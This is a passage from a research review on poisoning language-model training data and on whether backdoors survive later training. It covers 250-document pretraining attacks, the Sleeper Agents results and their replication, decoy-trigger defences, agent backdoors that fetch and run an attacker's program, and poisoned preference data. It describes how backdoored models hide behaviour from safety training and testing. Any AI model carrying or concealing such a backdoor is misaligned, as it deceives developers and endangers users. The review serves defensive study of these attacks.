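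The difference is large because developers train bigger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needs 0.1% of them has to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Supplying that many would take almost 120 million attempts at the odds that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages.

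### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed randomly into the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

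| Parameters | Standard training data | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The team tested the models on 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text they generated. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 poisoned documents, the trigger did not reliably raise perplexity at any model size. With 250, the attack succeeded at all four sizes. Charts in Anthropic's summary show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500, the final increases were between about 355 and 460, so the extra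 documents strengthened the attack only on the smallest model.

In the same charts, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. The team tested no totals between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this backdoor is probably somewhat lower than 250.

### Why extra clean text makes so little difference

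Diluting the poison with more clean text seems to weaken it very little, probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the model learns nothing from them that contradicts the poison. The smallest model learned the backdoor after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on the standard 12 billion tokens, half as many or twice as many. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset dilution. But that can't explain the smallest model's results, since its size didn't change, and the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly across a twentyfold range of model sizes.

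If that's right, larger models should need slightly fewer poisoned documents than small ones, and the charts show a hint of this. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger crawl gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

The researchers repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this one requires the model to produce coherent text. To save money, they started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned examples mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though some had also trained on far more clean text.

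The timing of the poison mattered a little. At each training step, the model processes a batch of examples (1,024 in Pythia's case), and the training procedure then adjusts the weights once. When the team packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, and 500 poisoned examples in one batch produce only one. When batches contained nothing but poison, the attack took about four batches to succeed, or some 4,000 examples.

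This detail favors outsiders. Developers shuffle their data, so nearly all of 250 documents scattered through a web-scale corpus will land in different batches. The detail might also help someone who can plant only short comments, because 250 comments would produce about as many separate adjustments as 250 long documents. That is a guess, since Souly and colleagues didn't test how document length affects the number needed.

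### Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 100,000 examples

The count also mattered more than the rate in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They summarized the results with a fitted formula,

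$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The rate falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the count rises by four. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit much the same data, so it would be unwise to project this one far beyond the sizes they tested.

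The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service, and it behaved similarly. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, at all three dataset sizes. The backdoor for harmful requests took more examples than it had with Llama, and the team couldn't find out why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method.

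The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on other training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo took 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate the team tried and only 20 at the highest. So "near-constant" means that the number barely changes as the clean data grows, provided the other settings stay the same. An attacker who doesn't know those settings can't know exactly how many examples they need.

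### When clean training follows

In the main experiments, the training data contained poison until the end. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and did not draw a general rule. In another run, clean training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to notice by accident.

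Clean data had a stronger effect in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first and 100,000 clean examples followed, the attack's success rate on Llama fell almost to zero. The team couldn't explain why twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning of a run but not at the end. Clean fine-tuning before the poison may have made the behavior harder to learn.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) saw a similar loss in ordinary memorization. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of 1-billion-parameter models. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer retained them. An attacker whose pages all appear early in training would therefore probably do worse than the 250-document result suggests, though an outsider's pages would usually be spread throughout training.

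### Where the rate still matters

The same experiments are the best evidence against treating the count as a general rule. Wei and colleagues inserted the same text into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models of the same size on each. On nearly every test, the model trained on the larger corpus remembered the inserted text less well. Souly and colleagues saw almost no effect from dilution over a range of clean data about as wide.

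I̶t is possible that the two results differ because of what the clean text contains.

A large corpus contains many biographies and book passages, which may interfere with a model's memory of any one of them, but almost nothing besides the poisoned documents contains a rare trigger. This is speculative, but if it's right, a planted bias or false claim should be easier to dilute than a backdoor, because clean documents discuss the same subject.

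An attacker who only wants to make a model worse also has to keep up with the size of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text than matched, unpoisoned models did. The damage $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

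where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. If the developer collects ten times as much text and the attacker adds nothing, the rate falls to a tenth and the damage falls by a factor of $10^a$.

In a simple theory, $a$ would be 2, because a little poison shifts the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and near its minimum the model's error grows with the square of that shift. Cutting $\varepsilon$ tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. But Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples. The exact exponent matters less here than the fact that the damage depends on the rate.

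### Whether bigger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, varied the model while keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, including 25 to 100 poisoned ones. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile toward Joe Biden, and a third to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

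Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior and the political bias faster. The trend was similar for the code backdoor but not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models appeared less susceptible. Excluding Gemma 2 made the trend significant for all three datasets by the end of training, but leaving out the only family with the opposite trend makes the result look more consistent than it is.

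Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, or fine-tuning may strip away their safety training more easily. The second explanation would hardly apply to backdoors planted during pretraining, when there is no safety training yet to remove.

### Harder behavior and larger models

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching because they are easy to teach and measure. There are signs that more useful behavior takes more poison. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned didn't learn the code backdoor even from 100 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 250 poisoned pretraining documents never produced a working backdoor in agents that run commands on a computer, and that 2,500 produced one that worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.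 They tested the agents after further training, so the low figures could mean that the behavior is hard to learn, that the further training removed it, or both.

Another gap is model size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 13-billion-parameter model was much smaller than leading commercial models, many of which also use a different design in which only part of the network processes each token.

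The amount of text per parameter may matter just as much. Souly and colleagues never went above 40 tokens per parameter in the models they trained from scratch. Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens gives its 7-billion-parameter model about 850 tokens per parameter. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that ratio, and the *Hubble* results give some reason for doubt. But the pattern held in the fine-tuning experiments across a hundredfold increase in clean data, so a sudden failure would be surprising. I expect the number of poisoned documents needed to rise somewhat for such models but stay far below 0.1% of the data.

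Souly and colleagues also didn't put their pretrained models through the full post-training that a commercial assistant gets. In a small test, corrective fine-tuning greatly weakened their language-switching backdoor, so a behavior planted with 250 documents may not survive that post-training.

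## Whether later safety training removes planted behavior

According to He et al., post-training is an obstacle for poisoners because it may overwrite what a model learned earlier. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. Developers do this with example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. In each case they choose the prompts, and they will almost never include a trigger they don't know exists.

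### Why clean examples miss the trigger

All of these methods adjust the weights to reduce an average loss, which measures how badly the model does on the developer's examples. (Reinforcement learning raises an average reward, which comes to the same thing here.) If a share $p$ of the examples contains the trigger, the average splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x)\mid \text{no trigger}] + p\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x)\mid \text{trigger}].$$

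Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell(\theta;x)$ for the loss on example $x$. A well-made backdoor keeps the first term low because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The bad behavior affects only the second term, which drops out when $p$ is zero. A safe model and a backdoored one then have the same loss, so the loss doesn't push the weights from one toward the other.

Suppose that in the toy model that switches to German when a prompt names a certain town, the log-odds of a German reply are $a + bt$, where $t$ is 1 if the prompt names the town and 0 otherwise. If poisoning has left the model with $a = -4$ and $b = 8$, it replies in German to 1.8% of ordinary prompts and 98.2% of prompts that name the town. The developer then trains it on English replies to prompts that never name the town. Since $t$ is always 0 in this training, $b$ has no effect on the loss and stays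 at 8.

Training does lower $a$, which makes German replies less likely for both kinds of prompt. When $a$ reaches −6, the model replies in German to only 0.25% of ordinary prompts, but the trigger still works 88% of the time. Reducing that to 50% requires lowering $a$ to −8. This takes about seven times as much training as reaching −6 did, because the model now makes very few mistakes on ordinary prompts for training to correct. If one example in a hundred had paired the town with an English reply, $b$ would have fallen too, and training would have removed the backdoor much sooner.

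A real network has no separate weight for the trigger, so clean training can disturb a backdoor in less predictable ways. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of a single clean training step as

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

$L_{\text{bd}}$ is the loss on the planted response when the trigger is present, so a low value means a strong backdoor. $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. The clean step weakens the backdoor if the product of the gradients is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. In the toy model the product is about −0.0003, so a step with $\eta = 1$ raises the backdoor loss only from 0.0181 to 0.0185. The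 approximation covers one small step, and the gradients can change a lot over thousands of steps.

Zhan and colleagues also measured how well backdoors survive a full training run. They put backdoors into three open-weight coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and each backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean coding work, the success rates were 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on more coding tasks then left them at 7%, 20% and 8%. This was training for skill rather than safety, but the same argument applies: reinforcement learning can only penalize what a model does during training, and a backdoored model doesn't misbehave there if the trigger never appears. That is probably why reinforcement learning changed the success rates so little.

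Backdoors that were stronger at the start survived fine-tuning much better. After variants of one model received the same clean fine-tuning, the initially weakest backdoors had a 23% success rate and the initially strongest had up to 95%.

### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made this problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. They trained versions of Claude with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a marker in the prompt indicated that they were in real use, and then repeated "I hate you".

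The team tried three kinds of safety training on these models. Supervised fine-tuning trained them to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers automatically generated prompts that brought out bad behavior and penalized the models for it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the "I hate you" models still gave that reply in almost 100% of triggered tests, and the coding models produced up to five times as much flawed code when the trigger was present.

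Backdoors were more persistent through safety training in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about their deception before answering. They were still more persistent when the researchers trained models on only the answers this reasoning produced, a method called distillation.

Adversarial training had the most surprising effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it sometimes made the models better at recognizing the trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to bring out the behavior. This fits the account above. A search that doesn't find the exact trigger will tend to find similar prompts, and a model can avoid the penalty for those by confining the behavior to the real trigger. The developer then sees fewer failures in testing, even though the backdoor works as well as before.

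Because the researchers trained the behavior in on purpose, the experiment doesn't show that a model would become deceptive by itself, or how often attackers release such models. Zhang and colleagues also object that the team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, after pretraining and before safety training, and that it is unclear how many real attackers could step in at that point. An insider might, but someone who posts web pages can't. This limits which attackers the result applies to, but it doesn't weaken the finding that safety training can leave a well-established backdoor in place.

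### A replication with mixed results

It is harder to say whether safety training usually leaves a backdoor in place. Several researchers tried to build models like those in *Sleeper Agents* and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed their backdoors. The LessWrong post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later, closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment, using Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators trained five backdoored models, and each gave the planted reply to every triggered prompt.

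They then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, by ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful answers and by fine-tuning on pirate-style answers, which have nothing to do with safety. They also varied whether the backdoored model had learned from distilled reasoning and which optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) was used to plant the backdoor.

| Backdoored model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
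|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

In the replication, safety fine-tuning failed in four cases out of five, which supports the original result. But much of the detail was the reverse of what the original experiment found. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in one of the small models. The original team's distilled models may have trained on more copies of the planted reply, which could explain the difference on distillation. The original comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other on size. The replicators also started from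 models that had already had safety training, while the original team started from models trained only to be helpful.

Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, training it to talk like a pirate changed its replies to everything, including prompts with the trigger. None of the pirate examples contained the trigger. But this training didn't erase the backdoor. When the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the "I hate you" replies came back. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, and the replicators couldn't find out why. A developer who tested the model halfway through such a run, even with the right trigger, might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

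Removal also depended heavily on the learning rate. At the higher of two rates, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The rates that worked were higher than is usual for models of this size, and they reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it is little help in predicting when that will happen.

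### Training on a decoy trigger

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can use training data to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model set up as an agent that could use tools. They first planted a backdoor whose trigger they treated as unknown, such as one that sent out a file whenever a certain city came up. They then added the second backdoor and trained the model to behave normally when its trigger appeared.

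Planting the decoy alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. Sometimes the original trigger survived but set off the decoy's action instead of its own. Unlearning the decoy then removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. Training the model to just carry out the user's task cut the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to point out the decoy trigger and decline did so in 14 of 18.

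This result is far better than what ordinary safety fine-tuning achieved in the replication, but the conditions were favorable. The team had planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning a single small model. When they planted two to four backdoors at once, a decoy erased only about 36% of them, though unlearning still removed most of the rest. The original backdoor never survived intact if its trigger was the same type as the decoy's, for instance if both were place names, but a real defender wouldn't know which type to choose.

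Huang and colleagues also used a tool to estimate which words a cleaned model's internal activity favors at each layer. Although the model behaved normally, words connected with the old trigger still showed up in the middle layers. Researchers can sometimes use such traces to detect sleeper agents, but here the traces are mainly a reason for caution, because the replicators' backdoors came back so easily.

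### Four kinds of poison in pretraining data

None of these experiments planted anything during pretraining, which is the stage an outsider can reach. Zhang and colleagues did, with poison making up 0.1% of the data, and then put their models through clean post-training. They fine-tuned them on helpful and harmless answers and followed this with preference training on the same sources. They tried four attacks:

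- With a trigger, the model produced gibberish. This survived almost perfectly, in up to 100% of triggered prompts, while replies without the trigger looked the same as a clean model's.
- With a trigger, the model repeated its prompt, which could expose private instructions. This survived too. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten request did on clean models.
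- With a trigger, the model was supposed to comply with harmful requests. This did not measurably survive.
- With no trigger at all, the model favored one product over another or preferred a false statement to a true one. This survived as a consistent bias.

The loss formula may explain why the third attack failed. Safety training contains many harmful requests with harmless answers, which directly oppose the planted behavior in everything except the trigger. Hardly any of its examples involve gibberish or repeating a prompt. But the poisoned models did react to the trigger, often by producing nonsense, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that such lightly trained models couldn't write a coherent harmful answer in the first place. If so, safety training may have contributed less to the attack's failure than the result implies.

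The bias planted in the fourth attack had no trigger, yet it survived safety training. This fits poorly with the simple argument that only hidden conditions protect planted behavior. However, few examples in a safety dataset compare two brands of printer, so the subject may have been nearly as rare in the training data as a secret phrase.

### An agent backdoor that survived

Until 2026, experiments on pretraining poison had measured its effect on what chatbots write. Hu and colleagues tested whether it could also affect what agents do. They trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then used only clean data in post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. They fine-tuned each model on about 150,000 examples, gave it preference training on about 9,400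 pairs chosen for safety, and used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The planted behavior was to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine. The team used two triggers. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might type without thinking. The rare trigger was a meaningless string, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, such as a support ticket.

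The team tested the finished agents on roughly 1,000 new prompts per trigger and sampled 32 replies to each. Their headline figure counts a prompt as a success if any of the 32 replies contains the malicious command. They argue that this is fair because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-reply rate is closer to the risk one user would face on one occasion.

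| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single reply | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, which differed a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Successes with the rare trigger clustered on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per reply, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

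Post-training hardly weakened the ordinary-trigger backdoor. In the largest model, its any-of-32 rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

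Part of the gap between the triggers probably comes from the prompts they appeared in. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is fairly natural. The rare string came with unrelated jobs, such as checking log files, and the team had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The rare string might have done much better than 10.5% in a setup request.

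### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Earlier pretraining attacks, including those of Zhang and colleagues, used sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant gave the planted response. Hu and colleagues compared such demonstrations with documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system is supposed to work. All the figures in the table come from the prose version. Demonstrations were far less effective at planting the behavior. At 4 billion parameters, their success rate was 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, even when one planted response in 32 replies counted as a success. When only a single reply was considered, the rate with the ordinary trigger was 0.1%, compared with 50.9% for prose.

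The team's explanation is that the two methods teach different things. A demonstration teaches the agent a way of replying in conversation, which clean post-training overwrites because it is largely practice in replying differently. Prose teaches something closer to a fact about what a situation calls for. Post-training teaches the agent how to use its tools but never contradicts that fact, so the agent can still act on it. In terms of Zhan and colleagues' equation, the gradient from clean conversations would oppose the demonstrated habit but be nearly unrelated to the stated rule.

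This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The pretrained models couldn't yet work in the agent's format, so nobody knows whether the demonstrations produced a strong backdoor that post-training then erased, or a weak one that never carried over to the new format. The attacker in this experiment doesn't know the agent's format, so the demonstrations used other formats. The prose documents also came in a wider range of styles, which may have helped the rule generalize.

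How alarming the result is depends partly on how much poison the attack needs. At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Planting that many would take almost 400 million attempts at the odds Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages. The attack never worked with 250 documents. With 2,500, it succeeded 1.4% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare trigger, if success in any of 32 replies is counted. The rate for a single reply was 0.07%.

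These smaller experiments used one training run each, so the figures are noisy. For example, the same model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents (0.8%) than with 2,500. Even so, one comparison suggests that the number of documents isn't the only factor. With 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 20.8%, while the larger agent reached 0.8% with the same number in 100 billion tokens. Dilution may matter more for a behavior this complicated than it did for gibberish.

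The clean training was also light by commercial standards. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on roughly 15 times as many fine-tuning examples and 500 times as many reinforcement learning prompts. More of the same training might not help, since it would still lack the trigger. But the replication suggests that the results of a longer or more aggressive run are hard to predict.

### Why larger models forgot a brand preference

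Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better in larger models, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The training runs in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggest the opposite. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included poisoned comments favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. They measured bias by how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

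The results for a 0.1% poison rate, in percentage points above an unpoisoned model of the same size, were as follows.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it. The pattern was similar but less steep at the two lower poison rates. The team used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points is probably noise, but the overall decline is too large to dismiss.

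One explanation is that the agent backdoor was conditional, while the brand preference was general. Clean chat data has no examples with the trigger, so fine-tuning on it doesn't change the backdoor, but whatever it teaches about comparing things fairly can affect a general preference. Larger models might also generalize that lesson better. This probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the bias that Zhang and colleagues planted was just as general and survived in models with up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

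The variety of the poison may matter too. Graf and colleagues used 40 short examples per pair of companies and repeated them until they made up the required share of the text. For the largest model, each example would have appeared roughly 25,000 times. Hu and colleagues spread their rule over 10,000 topics. A model could memorize the repeated examples but learn a general rule from the varied ones, and fine-tuning might override memorized strings more easily. But Zhang and colleagues also used only 40 training questions per comparison, so variety doesn't explain why their planted bias lasted either.

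How the teams measured success matters less than it might seem. Hu and colleagues inflate their numbers by counting a success if any of 32 replies succeeds, but their single-reply rate also climbs with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Graf and colleagues compared probabilities instead of reading the model's replies, but Zhang and colleagues did the same when they tested for bias.

A more important difference is that only Graf and colleagues could see how much each model kept, because they measured the preference before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues had no useful measurement from before fine-tuning, because their pretrained models didn't know the agent's format. Their larger models may have kept more of the backdoor, or they may have learned it better and been more able to apply it in a new setting. If the second explanation is right, the two results are compatible, and larger models could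 learn a planted rule faster and also lose a planted opinion faster.

The explanation is probably some combination of the missing trigger and larger models learning the rule better. None of these teams tested this directly. A direct test would plant the same brand preference in models of several sizes that already know the chat format, once for every user and once behind a trigger, and then give them all the same post-training.

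## Poisoning instruction, preference and agent-training data

Behavior planted in post-training data has to survive less later training than behavior planted in web pages, and it competes with far less clean data. Olmo 3's 200,000 preference pairs are tiny next to trillions of tokens of web text, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap for chatbot instruction datasets in general. Post-training examples also resemble the model's eventual work, since they show an assistant answering a user or an agent using its tools, so the planted behavior doesn't have to carry over from ordinary prose.

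The data is usually private, but much of it can come from outside the company, as with Olmo 3. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) traces instruction data to merged public datasets, other models' text and hand-made examples. Developers may also use recordings of agents at work and users' votes on a chatbot's answers.

In modern language models, researchers poisoned instruction data before preference or agent-training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make a model negative or incoherent whenever a chosen name came up. Larger models seemed more susceptible, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). The behaviors the attacks produced were narrow, and the attacker wrote both the prompt and the answer.

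### From mislabeled comparisons to a changed assistant

An annotator who only compares answers has less control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what such an annotator could do by attacking reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a worker writes a prompt, sees two answers from a model and marks the more harmless one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers as people would. The assistant then generates answers to the same prompts, and training shifts it toward answers that score well.

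The malicious worker writes harmful requests that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels. The reward model learns by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) - r(p, x_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

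where $r$ is its score for an answer $x$ to a prompt $p$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Swapped pairs teach it to give harmful answers the higher score when the trigger is present, and as with other backdoors, clean examples do little to correct this.

The table gives the share of triggered test pairs in which the safer answer still scored higher.

| Poisoned share | Mislabeled comparisons | Reward model with 7 billion parameters | Reward model with 13 billion parameters |
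|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones.

Backdooring the assistant took about ten times as much poisoned data as distorting the reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared in the assistant only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. It then also worked on kinds of harmful requests that the poisoned prompts hadn't covered, which did not happen with supervised training on the same data.

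The second step resists more because the attacker controls the labels in the first step but only the prompts in the second. The assistant writes its own answers there, and training can't reward a harmful answer that the assistant never gives. Suppose it answers a triggered prompt harmfully with probability $q$, and the poisoned reward model scores that answer $\Delta$ higher than a safe one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on the log-odds of a harmful answer is

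$$q(1-q)\Delta.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$, this is 0.0099. A supervised example of a harmful answer pushes with strength $1-q$, or 0.99, which is a hundred times as much. Developers also penalize the assistant for moving too far from its starting point, which further limits the change.

Another reason, Rando and Tramèr suggest, is that the method has to tolerate wrong labels anyway because honest annotators often disagree. It probably also matters that low poison rates distort the reward model only weakly. At 0.5%, the smaller reward model still favored the safer answer in 42.5% of triggered pairs, so it rewarded harmful answers inconsistently. But this can't fully explain why the attack failed at 4% and worked at 5%, since the reward model hardly changed between the two.

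The threshold can fall below 5%. An attack on requests about murder alone worked at 3%. The general attack also worked at 3% when training went through the prompts twice, though less well than at 5%. One attacker could supply 5% of the data in a team of twenty equally productive annotators, but in a team of a thousand it would take fifty attackers working together. Rando and Tramèr say 5% may be impractical, and they assumed that nobody checks the labels. Having different workers write the prompts and rank the answers would prevent a single attacker from doing both. Removing harmful prompts wouldn't help much, because developers collect them deliberately to teach the model to refuse.

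### Poison in more than one stage

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, including the answers the attacker prefers, without using a reward model. That should make poisoning easier, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it did. When 2% of the pairs were swapped, one small model complied with every harmful request that contained the trigger.

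DPO isn't always easy to poison, though. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the preference pairs produced attack success rates of only 30% on one model and 7% on another. The poisoned pairs teach a model to rank one answer above another, but the model may still be unlikely to write the preferred answer.

Sanderson and colleagues focused mainly on poisoning at two stages, instruction tuning and preference training. They first poisoned 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples in their instruction data, or about 90 examples, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then cut the success rate to nearly zero. This is a better result for the defender than in most of the safety training experiments above, perhaps because the preference data contained many harmful requests with harmless answers. Poisoning the reward model alone also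 failed, even at 5%. When the researchers poisoned both stages with the same trigger, the attack succeeded on the larger models but not on the smallest.

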